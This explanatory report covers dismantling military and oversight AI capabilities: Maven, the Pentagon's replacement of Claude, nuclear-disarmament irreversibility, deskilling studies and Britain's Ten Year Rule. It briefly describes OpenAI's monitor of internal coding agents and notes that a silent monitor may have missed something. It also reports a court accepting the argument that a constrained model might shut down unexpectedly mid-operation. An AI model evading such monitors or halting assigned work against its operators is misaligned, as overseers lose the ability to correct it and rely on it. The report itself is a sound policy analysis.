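# Dismantling AI-enabled security capabilities: when it is safe and how to keep a way back

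## What dismantling an AI security capability involves

An AI-enabled security capability is the combination of models, data, computers, people, procedures and approvals that lets an organisation use artificial intelligence for defence or oversight. Armed forces use such capabilities to sort intelligence, plan operations and defend networks, and AI companies use them to monitor other AI systems. Dismantling one can mean anything from switching it off for a month to deleting the model, dispersing the staff and cancelling the contract. "Drawdown" covers all of these deliberate reductions, and "reconstitution" means rebuilding the capability afterwards. Most writing on military AI is about how to acquire and control it, with very little on giving it up, so anyone facing that decision has to borrow from older fields, especially nuclear disarmament.

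The word "AI" covers too many kinds of system to be useful in planning a retirement. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) examine military uses one by one, from target recommendation to drone swarms to office paperwork, and argue that a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Retirement also differs between systems. Cancelling a face-recognition subscription is a small matter compared with closing a platform that whole commands use to plan their work.

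### The parts of a capability

The US military's Maven Smart System is a platform of that larger kind. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, describes it as a tactical platform that analyses and fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. The office has been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, as Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Maven's software, made by Palantir, now also combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data into one picture for commanders. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that its users had doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran.

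Wood and colleagues class this kind of software as decision support. Such systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote the decision rules by hand and could retype them if they were lost. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, so rebuilding a lost one requires its training data and a new training run.

In the smaller example, which concerns oversight, OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents it uses internally. These agents are AI programs that write and run software with little supervision. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor reads each session after it ends, checks the agent's actions and recorded reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. OpenAI built it on one of its own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor is part of the company's oversight capacity, meaning the people,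 tools and legal powers used to test, monitor and correct AI systems.

Both examples break down into the same eight parts. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and they are stored as a file. The data include what the model learned from and what it works on each day. The computers may be hard to replace, because classified data restrict where a model can run. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and called secure computing one of its biggest challenges. The links to other software bring data in and send results out.

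Accreditation, the formal security approval a system needs before it may run on a protected network, is slow. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Stanley says the whole path from a call for proposals to permission to operate can take up to 18 months, and that the approvals are a bottleneck that is very hard to get around. Trained users come next, along with the procedures they have built around the tool.

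The last two parts, the supplier and the legal authority, largely involve contracts and official documents. A Marine Corps message quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes Maven as government-owned but contractor-operated commercial software, holding data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. The contract with Palantir has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Stanley prefers paying for a licence to owning software. Smaller countries will have less choice, because Argüello (2026) expects most states to buy or license military AI and become dependent as a result. Legal authority means the statutes, orders and budget lines that entitle an organisation to run the system. For Maven, it includes a March 2026 memo in which the deputy defence secretary ordered the department to make the system a formal programme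 of record, meaning one with its own standing place in the budget.

Losing any one of the eight can stop the capability, even if the other seven are intact. For example, an analyst cannot use a model without an approved network to run it on, or after the licence has lapsed.

### Reasons for retiring one, and ways to get it wrong

The most welcome reason to retire a capability is that the threat has gone. South Africa dismantled a small nuclear arsenal as apartheid ended. Ford (2024) notes in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* that the regional communist threat that had preoccupied the country's planners was disappearing at the same time. A more common reason is that something better exists. By Stanley's count, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

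Commercial AI models are replaced faster than weapons. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent access to models. A leading model version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer rivals, and model developers typically stopped offering a version after sixteen months. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and Zhang and colleagues expect organisations with tested, built-in connections to move more slowly. A military user's supplier could still retire a model before the user has switched to another.

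Operators may also dismantle a system because it proves unsafe or unlawful, because money runs short, or because a treaty requires it, as the INF and START treaties did for certain nuclear missiles and their launchers. No comparable treaty covers military AI. States have discussed autonomous weapons in a UN expert group with a 2024–26 mandate, but the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes the central question, which types and uses to prohibit, as still open to debate. A supplier and customer may also fall out, as the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon did. A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

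The reason for dismantling a capability largely determines which parts are worth saving. If the threat has gone, all the parts still work, and the decision depends on what they cost to keep. If the supplier has gone, the organisation still has the need, the data and the users, so the task is to find a replacement. If the system was unlawful, its records and the working habits formed around it may share the fault, and the organisation perhaps should not keep an easy way to restore it.

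An organisation can retire a capability too early, too late or carelessly. Ford gives the example of the United States cutting too far after the Cold War, when it shrank its nuclear weapons industry until it could maintain its existing arsenal but could not build significant numbers of new weapons. Rebuilding has begun, and Ford calls it "difficult, slow, and expensive". He also suspects that the gap has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals, but this is conjecture, since both have other motives.

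Dismantling a system too late wastes money and can also harm people directly. According to a commentary that the Naval Postgraduate School (2026) circulated in its acquisition newsletter, decades-old systems take up a disproportionate share of US defence budgets, and staff have to "babysit" software that no supplier supports any more. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, which treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. As Frimpong (2026) recounts in *AI Debris*, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused some 26,000 families and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

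Frimpong uses the Dutch case to argue that a system can keep causing problems after it is switched off, through what he calls "AI debris". Old risk scores stay in the records, where later staff take them for facts. Thresholds set by the model remain in use as "best practice". People who stopped exercising their own judgement do not regain it as soon as the software is removed, and if several firms and offices shared the work, it may be unclear who is responsible for the damage. These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin, so his list is best read as a set of things to check for. Most of the Dutch harm came from running the system for six years, and little of it from the way officials withdrew it. Frimpong's other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it marked down women, and he concedes that nobody has published an account of what happened to the company's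 hiring afterwards.

### Irreversibility as a scale

Retiring a capability too early is a far graver mistake if restoring it takes ten years rather than a week. Difficulty of reversal is therefore the property of a drawdown that most needs a clear definition. The most useful definition comes from a study for the Swiss foreign ministry by VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in checking treaty compliance.

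*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) argues that the dictionary sense of "irreversible", that something cannot be undone, is unusable for disarmament, because a state that has given up nuclear weapons can always build them again if it has the will and the resources. It therefore defines irreversibility by the cost and difficulty of going back, so disarmament can be more or less irreversible.

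A country that takes its warheads apart but leaves its factories alone is at the low end of the scale, because it can put the warheads together again. It moves up the scale as it destroys the uranium and plutonium from the warheads, closes or converts the plants that assemble weapons, and then closes or converts the plants that make the nuclear material. It moves further up by placing what is left under international inspection and by giving up its missiles and bombers. By then rearmament would be slow and expensive, and other countries would probably notice it in time to act.

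Even a single component, such as plutonium, can be dealt with in ways that are easier or harder to reverse. A state can store its plutonium ready for use, mix it with highly radioactive waste so that recovering it becomes a major industrial job, or burn it in reactors until a truckload of spent fuel holds only a few grams. In the past, states have mostly chosen steps that are easier to reverse. The "disablement" of North Korea's Yongbyon site aimed to delay a restart by about a year, and when Cliff and colleagues wrote, no treaty had obliged the United States or Russia to dismantle any warheads.

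Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state who worked on non-proliferation, objects to describing disarmament as irreversible. Strict irreversibility, he says, "is simply a fiction", because a country that once built nuclear weapons from nothing can do so again, and far more easily now that everyone knows it is possible and many people know roughly how. Diplomats have demanded irreversible disarmament, as a conference of the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 2000, but Ford argues that no state can have a duty to do the impossible.

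All of this is true, but it doesn't undermine the VERTIC scale. Ford objects to how treaty conferences use the word, but he grants that the difficulty, duration and expense of rearming are "all matters of degree", and the scale measures exactly those. Cliff and colleagues also concede in their opening pages that all disarmament can be reversed, and they suggest speaking of "unarmed" rather than "disarmed" states.

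Ford also argues that reversibility can be a good thing. In the 1990s the United States kept a reserve of retired warheads in storage instead of dismantling them, as a hedge in case the judgement behind its cuts proved wrong. Without that reserve, he argues, Washington would have cut its deployed arsenal more slowly and stopped sooner. Cliff and colleagues set out similar reasoning along with the objections to it, which are that a state that keeps its weapons workshops ready for use can cheat more easily, and that several such states might race one another to rearm in a crisis. The two sides disagree about how far up the scale a state should go.

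The scale needs one change before it is applied to AI. It treats cost, time and difficulty as if they rose together, which is roughly true of a plutonium plant but not of an AI capability. Restoring a saved copy of the weights is quick and cheap, a fresh accreditation may take more than a year, and recovering the tacit knowledge of experienced users, which nobody has fully written down, may take longer still. It makes more sense to place each of the eight parts on the scale separately, bearing in mind that the whole capability returns no sooner than its slowest part.

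### How software differs from hardware

A model's weights don't corrode like metal or age like explosives. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a system trained in 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did on its release. Physical decay will never force a decision to retire it, but it still becomes less useful as better models appear and as the world changes from what its training data describes. Engineers call the latter drift, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists it among the reasons why models need maintenance after release. For example, a model trained to recognise one army's vehicles will do worse once that army buys new ones. A stored model can therefore be perfectly preserved and no longer fit for the job, which rarely happens with a stored shell.

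Weights can also be copied, like any file. An inspector who watches technicians dismantle a warhead knows that one fewer exists, but an inspector who watches someone delete a file can't tell whether there are copies elsewhere. This makes it easy to keep a way back and hard to prove that a capability has been given up permanently. The closest parallel in the nuclear literature is what Cliff and colleagues call the endurance of knowledge, the fact that people who know how to build a bomb go on knowing it. Weights put their holder in a stronger position than knowledge alone does, because they are a finished component, but the holder still needs computers, current data and somebody who knows what to do with the output.

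The third difference is that software changes in use. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) argue that AI systems are a problem for the Pentagon's purchasing rules because they depend on shifting data and evolving models. This is at least as much of a problem for retiring them, because the system being retired will no longer match its original paperwork. Maven, for example, started as a tool to connect intelligence with operations. The department is now extending it to force readiness, supply chains and budgeting, and Stanley describes military units reconstructing the processes built around it.

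### The UNIDIR project

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, starts from these differences in the one project devoted specifically to the subject. *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026), announced on 13 March, sets out two years of work under Zena Assaad, a fellow of the institute. The project will examine what counts as the end of life of software, what forms decommissioning can take, and whether repurposing a system is one of them. UNIDIR plans expert workshops in several regions and wants the results to feed into international technical standards. It also promises a framework for deciding when a system is no longer fit for purpose, because it says running one past that point creates safety and legal risks.

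Repurposing has a nuclear precedent. START let its parties convert nuclear bombers to conventional roles if they based the converted aircraft apart from the nuclear ones, kept them away from nuclear weapon stores, and altered them so that they looked different and could not carry nuclear arms. Cliff and colleagues warn that a state could undo some conversions quickly. The risk is greater with software, because the same model may serve civilian and military users on the same day without any visible change. UNIDIR lists the overlap between civil and military uses as a complication.

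The project had published no findings by early December 2026. The institute has meanwhile published on other aspects of military AI. *Agentic AI and International Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines the risks of AI agents. Before the project, Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) wrote that governance of military AI has to run from first concept to decommissioning and cover institutions and working practices as well as the technology. Nobody has yet described in detail what decommissioning should involve.

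UNIDIR's test of fitness for purpose suits decisions to retire a model that drift has made unreliable or one that breaks the law. It is less helpful when a system works as well as ever but the threat it guards against may have disappeared.

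## Finding out who and what depends on the system

Before judging whether a capability has outlived the threat it was built for, an operator needs to know what else would stop working without it. The system's official purpose is a poor guide, because analysts build daily routines around the system, programmers connect other software to it, and commanders get used to how fast it produces results. Much of this goes unrecorded, since nobody needs a record while the system is running. The operator should make one before the switch-off, while the system is still generating access logs and its users are still available to explain how they rely on it.

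### An inventory and a trial

The work starts with lists of users, connected software, approvals and manual fallbacks. The list of users should come from access logs, since organisation charts leave out people who borrowed the tool for some other job. It should also show what each person uses the tool for. The heaviest users are worth interviewing. When the Pentagon began dropping the AI model Claude in March 2026, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* identified the "power users" with the most customised workflows as having the most to lose.

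Connected software is harder to list. Some programs send data to the system, others use its output, and a few of those connections will be invisible from the outside. Software companies subcontract to one another, so a user may not know that an application relies on a particular firm's model. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) raised this problem about the same removal. The operator therefore has to ask every supplier what its product relies on and compare the answers with network traffic.

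The operator needs to know which accreditations cover the system itself, which cover larger systems that contain it, and which a replacement would have to obtain.

The list of manual fallbacks should state how people would do each task without the AI, how many of them it would take, how long they would need and when they last did it. Manual work can take far more labour. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, that is 4,000 hours of labour against four. Sankar sells the software, so the true ratio may be smaller. But even at a tenth of that ratio, nobody could use the old method unless the planners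 had been kept.

Expectations also rise to match what the tool can do. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that pressure to find more targets grows as any conflict goes on, and that after about two weeks a force is working through the list it started with. A headquarters in that position depends on the faster pace as much as on the software. A fallback that sustains only a twentieth of that pace may still be acceptable, but the commander should know that figure before the switch-off.

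Lists of dependencies include only what people know or remember, so the next step is to switch the system off for a trial period and record what breaks. Computer administrators do a crude version of this called a "scream test", in which they disconnect a server that nobody claims and wait for complaints. A security capability needs more care, so the operator should begin with one unit or one low-stakes task, warn anyone whose safety depends on the output, and keep the system loaded and accredited so that it can return within minutes. The trial must also be long enough to cover infrequent uses, such as a monthly report or an annual exercise, which a one-week trial will miss.

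Some failures produce no complaints. People may work more slowly, make more mistakes, quietly drop a task or take it to another tool. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) shows why they might be tempted to switch tools. In it, an unnamed US official who pays for Claude privately describes doing in 20 minutes at home work that would take four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. If people used private accounts more during a trial, that would be a sign of dependence not recorded in the complaints log.

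Alternating days with and without the AI gives a better measurement than a single long stoppage, because the same people do the same work under both conditions. Hospitals have run such trials, and the results are relevant to what happens to human skill.

### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best publicly documented case of a military organisation giving up an AI system it relied on. It happened in nearly the opposite order, with the deadline coming first and much of the inventory months later.

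In late 2024, Anthropic, which makes Claude, became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It had no connection to weapons. A source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* said Claude was mainly used to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them. Much of that work ran through Maven.

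Anthropic refused to let customers use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The same day, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk and promised "a seamless transition". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government later narrowed this ban to cover only work on defence contracts.

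The six months would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense, which obtained the second memo, found that each level of the hierarchy then took time to write its own instructions. The Air Force did not issue its order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May.

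Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to a year and a half. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Before the ban, an official conceded to Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that unnamed people familiar with the dispute expected a gap of three months or longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the war with Iran.

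The longest estimate came from Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security. He said in *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, that certifying a replacement for classified or military networks could take 12 to 18 months. A day later, Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributed the 18-month figure to Pentagon users, which made it sound like the Pentagon's own estimate.

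Several of these people had something to gain. Palantir profits if customers believe they can change models easily, and Saunders had helped the military adopt AI chatbots. But the estimates also covered different jobs, since the source close to Palantir meant installing the model and Saunders meant certifying it. An estimate is of little use to a planner who doesn't know which job it covers.

Just over seven months passed between the order and the announcement that use had ended. That is well under Saunders's range, but conditions were favourable. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the formal blacklisting, and the department's leaders wanted the change. Even so, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June.

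The department set its deadline before it had a full inventory. In a letter of 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic products in their systems, report back by 1 August and remove everything by 1 September. The laboratory wanted the remaining four weeks before the departmental deadline for paperwork and contract changes. Some contractors had heard earlier, but the reporting date fell five months after the original order. If the department had done the inventory first, it would have known whether six months was realistic and might have avoided moving the deadline twice.

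Anthropic was suing to overturn the ban, and Breaking Defense pointed out in July that a judge could make agencies and contractors undo much of the removal. That possibility gave them a good reason to document every connection before cutting it.

Davies also told officials to deal first with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, as Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. Units could ask for an exemption only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and they had to submit a plan for managing the risk. The systems due to be removed first were therefore also the most likely to need an exemption. This order makes sense if the main danger is that a supplier might sabotage the model, a fear that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering,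 described in an interview covered by Fortune (2026). If the main danger is an outage, it is better to start with minor systems, where a failure does little harm and reveals connections that nobody had listed.

### Conflicting accounts of when it ended

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, and that everything on Maven, or done by Palantir, had switched "months ago". But hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), a Russian-language account of a BBC report of 5 October, says Claude was still in active use for data analysis the week before that report. It attributes this to the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors. BBC News Mundo, the BBC's Spanish service, placed that kind of analysis inside Maven in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

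Both accounts may be partly right, because Maven's users did not all have the same setup. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said as early as 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in their version. Other parts of the military were still using Claude in the war with Iran that month. Michael may have been counting the main installations while some users elsewhere kept the old model, but this is a guess. Neither side offered documents, so "months ago" is best treated as unproven. Michael had a deadline to meet and a court case pending. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and those who had left the military may have been passing on what they had heard.

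Michael also did not say what his 90% was a percentage of. It could be systems, users, contracts or hours of work, and these would give very different figures if a few large systems moved early and many small ones remained. A proper inventory provides a total to measure progress against.

In early October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 39 days after the date implied by Hegseth's original order but only six days after the deadline in Davies's second memo. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) complained that nobody had explained the delay. A Korean report based on the BBC's, 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, which an early inventory would have revealed.

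A federal court in northern California ruled against one of the two legal designations behind the ban. Reuters reported that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, accepting Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

On 11 October Sankar said on television that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations. He said the department now used models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people building applications could choose among them. Michael had already reported that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. These are impressions from the main contractor and the official in charge of the change. Sankar also credited the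 ability to switch models with driving his company's commercial growth. To show convincingly that the change had no effect, they would need figures from before and after it, such as how long analysts took over a standard task and how many errors reviewers found.

### A test of replacement

The Pentagon replaced Claude with another company's model, and its analysts went on using a language model to summarise intelligence reports, so the case doesn't show that an armed force can give up an AI capability without harm. If the task had gone back to people, the department would have faced the gap between four hours and 4,000, and nothing that happened in 2026 indicates how it would have coped. The case does suggest that the model itself can be one of the easier parts to replace, at least when it works as a chatbot and several companies make similar ones. An agent that acts inside other software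 would probably be harder to remove.

The switch was also easier because Maven stayed in place. Palantir's platform kept its data connections, user accounts and familiar screens, and only the model behind them changed. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, since any supplier might fall behind its competitors. Having several models on the same platform fixes that problem but not the reliance on the platform itself, and nobody has yet tried to remove Palantir. A map of dependence should therefore mark every part that has only one source, and it should be updated after each replacement, because a different part may then depend on a single source.

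Even the owner of these systems could not easily show that the removal was complete. Davies's first memo required contractors to certify full compliance, but Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most vendors would find it "really hard" to certify that Anthropic was gone from their whole supply chain. For example, they might not be able to rule out open-source code that originated with the company. Contractors reported on themselves through an online form. Accounts of the Pentagon's best-known AI system conflicted even though the Pentagon had legal authority over its contractors and access to its own networks, advantages that an inspector checking a rival state would lack.

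Replacing a model also creates a risk that its users will miss errors. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and experienced users learn which answers to double-check. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency of people to leave too much to a machine, expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the switch. Users would be checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. People can like a tool before they have learned to spot its mistakes, so the fact that users prefer ChatGPT or find Grok fast does not show that they can catch the new model's errors. During a changeover, an operator can have both models answer a sample of the same questions, and can plant cases with known answers to see whether users catch the errors.

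### What happens to people's own skills

A manual fallback requires people who can still do the work. The most direct evidence on whether they can comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The tool was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

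The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the result held after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Busier doctors and different patients could account for some of the fall, so the result calls for caution. The researchers did not assign patients at random to the "before" and "after" groups, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, added that it had no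 data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have a large effect on what they find. The rate of advanced adenomas also hardly changed.

With the AI switched on, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced. This result is hard to interpret, because either the loss of attention outweighed the tool's help or something else about the clinics had changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and calls the finding "an early signal".

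The Polish doctors had the AI back within days, so a Norwegian trial came closer to a real withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group did significantly worse after the removal than at the start.

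Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies, which point in different directions. The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring, because its confidence intervals still allow for a modest loss and some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase. Those doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a decline. The experienced doctors had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. Intelligence analysts who get through far more material with AI than without it are in a different position.

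How long people have used a system probably matters a great deal. The Polish study covered three months. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system, with no AI in it, for more than a decade. After the system was removed, his team found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as Scientific American recounts in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Of all these cases, this one most resembles retiring a long-established capability, because the removal was real and complete and the lost skills were ordinary ones that nobody would have thought to protect.

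Staff who join after the AI arrives may never learn the manual method. In a randomised trial by researchers at Anthropic, 52 software engineers carried out a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had just done, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did especially badly on questions about finding errors. The trial measured learning in a single session, not the loss of old skills, but its result matters for any organisation with high turnover. A military unit whose members rotate every few years could lose its last people with unaided experience while every individual's record still looks fine.

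Comparable measurements on soldiers or intelligence analysts are missing. Emelia Probasco of CSET applies the concern to the armed forces in a *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI, human judgement and military decision-making, announced in CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). A paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, covered by Defense One, warns that widespread use of language models has a subtler effect, making people reason alike and pushing out other ways of approaching a problem. A trial switch-off that measured only speed would miss this, so its designers could also check whether analysts working alone still come up with competing explanations for the same evidence.

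Some managers are deliberately deepening the dependence. One US official told Vincent that staff may not submit work until they have run it through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn the new skill. An equivalent rule for the old skill would require staff to do some of their work without AI every month and have somebody score the results. Mori says there is "no established solution" to deskilling, so the benefit of such practice is unproven. The operator could at least use the scores to check whether the fallback on the list still exists.

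## Judging whether the threat has gone and how much warning there would be

A threat that has disappeared can come back, so anyone who retires a working capability relies on having time to restore it. A drawdown is safe against a returning threat only if rebuild time is no longer than warning time. Rebuild time runs from the decision to rebuild until the capability works again in use. Warning time runs from when somebody recognises that the threat is returning until the operator needs the capability against it. If a cyber-defence system takes a year to restore, two years' notice is long enough, but six months' notice would leave the network undefended for half a year.

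There is usually a delay between recognising a threat and deciding to do something about it, and these definitions leave it out. Adding it gives a stricter version of the test:

decision delay + rebuild time ≤ warning time

If a government sees the danger two years ahead, spends one year arguing about it and then needs 18 months to rebuild the capability, it will be six months late.

### Why both periods are easy to misjudge

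Planners can easily underestimate rebuild time if they consider only the software and not the slower parts. Warning time is harder to judge, because it depends on what an adversary intends and on how soon the defender is willing to believe it. Adversaries hide their preparations, and the early signs usually have an innocent explanation too. Retiring a system may also shorten the warning time that was supposed to make retiring it safe, because the system may have provided the warning. For example, an operator who switches off the AI that spots intrusions will learn of the next campaign later.

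A long quiet period is weak evidence that a threat has gone. An email filter that catches every malicious message leaves the inbox clean, whether attackers have given up or are still sending thousands of messages a day. The operator can tell which is happening from the filter's log of blocked messages. A defence that works by deterrence produces no such log, because the attacks it prevents never happen.

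Attacks can also succeed without anyone noticing. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes a test by CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency. Its red teams, which attack organisations to expose their weaknesses, took deep control of the networks at two operators of critical infrastructure. Only one of the two security teams detected the initial intrusion and contained it. The other organisation's incident records would have looked the same if nobody had attacked it. Similarly, when a monitor on an AI system never raises an alarm, there may have been nothing to detect, or the monitor may have missed it.

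An operator can use better evidence than incident counts to judge whether a threat has gone. Blocked attempts are more informative than successful ones, and what happens to similar organisations without the defence shows what it may have been preventing. A test attack shows whether the people watching would notice a real one. The operator can also consider what an adversary could do now, even if it has not done it recently. A trial switch-off is a good way to find hidden users but is much less useful for detecting adversaries, who may not notice a month's gap or may prefer to wait for a longer one.

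### Britain's Ten Year Rule

On 15 August 1919 the British War Cabinet decided to assume that the Empire would "not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years". Hansard's *Estimates 1919* records the war secretary confirming to Parliament that the army had based its budget on this assumption. The forecast was correct, as no great war came before 1929.

The trouble began in 1928, when Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence to restart the rule's ten years each day until somebody cancelled it. Ministers were to review it every year. The Cabinet cancelled the rule in March 1932, after Japan's attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai. Britain went to war in September 1939, so the assumption had been false from September 1929, although nobody could have known it at the time.

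That left seven and a half years, and Britain took more than half of them to approve its first full rearmament programme. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, traces the sequence. By the middle of 1933, officials were again discussing Germany as a potential enemy. In the autumn of 1934 the Cabinet gave itself five years to correct the accumulated shortages. It approved the full programme in February 1936, three years and seven months before the war.

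Spending followed the same path. *Interwar*, a chapter of a Cambridge history of the British and Commonwealth armies, puts total defence spending at £103 million in 1932/3, £114 million in 1934/5 and £382 million in 1938/9. By the last year of peace the army had all the money it could use, but it could expand only as fast as it could train people and industry could open new production lines.

The delay had several causes, and poor intelligence was not the main one. In 1934 a committee of officials named Germany as the "ultimate" potential enemy and proposed a five-year programme. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor, did not believe Germany would be ready for war within those five years and wanted to spread the army's share over a longer period. The country was recovering from the Depression, and the Treasury regarded sound finances as a "fourth arm" of defence that would let Britain outlast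 Germany in a long war. In the autumn of 1937 the minister for defence co-ordination was still reminding the chiefs of staff that re-equipment must not interfere with normal trade.

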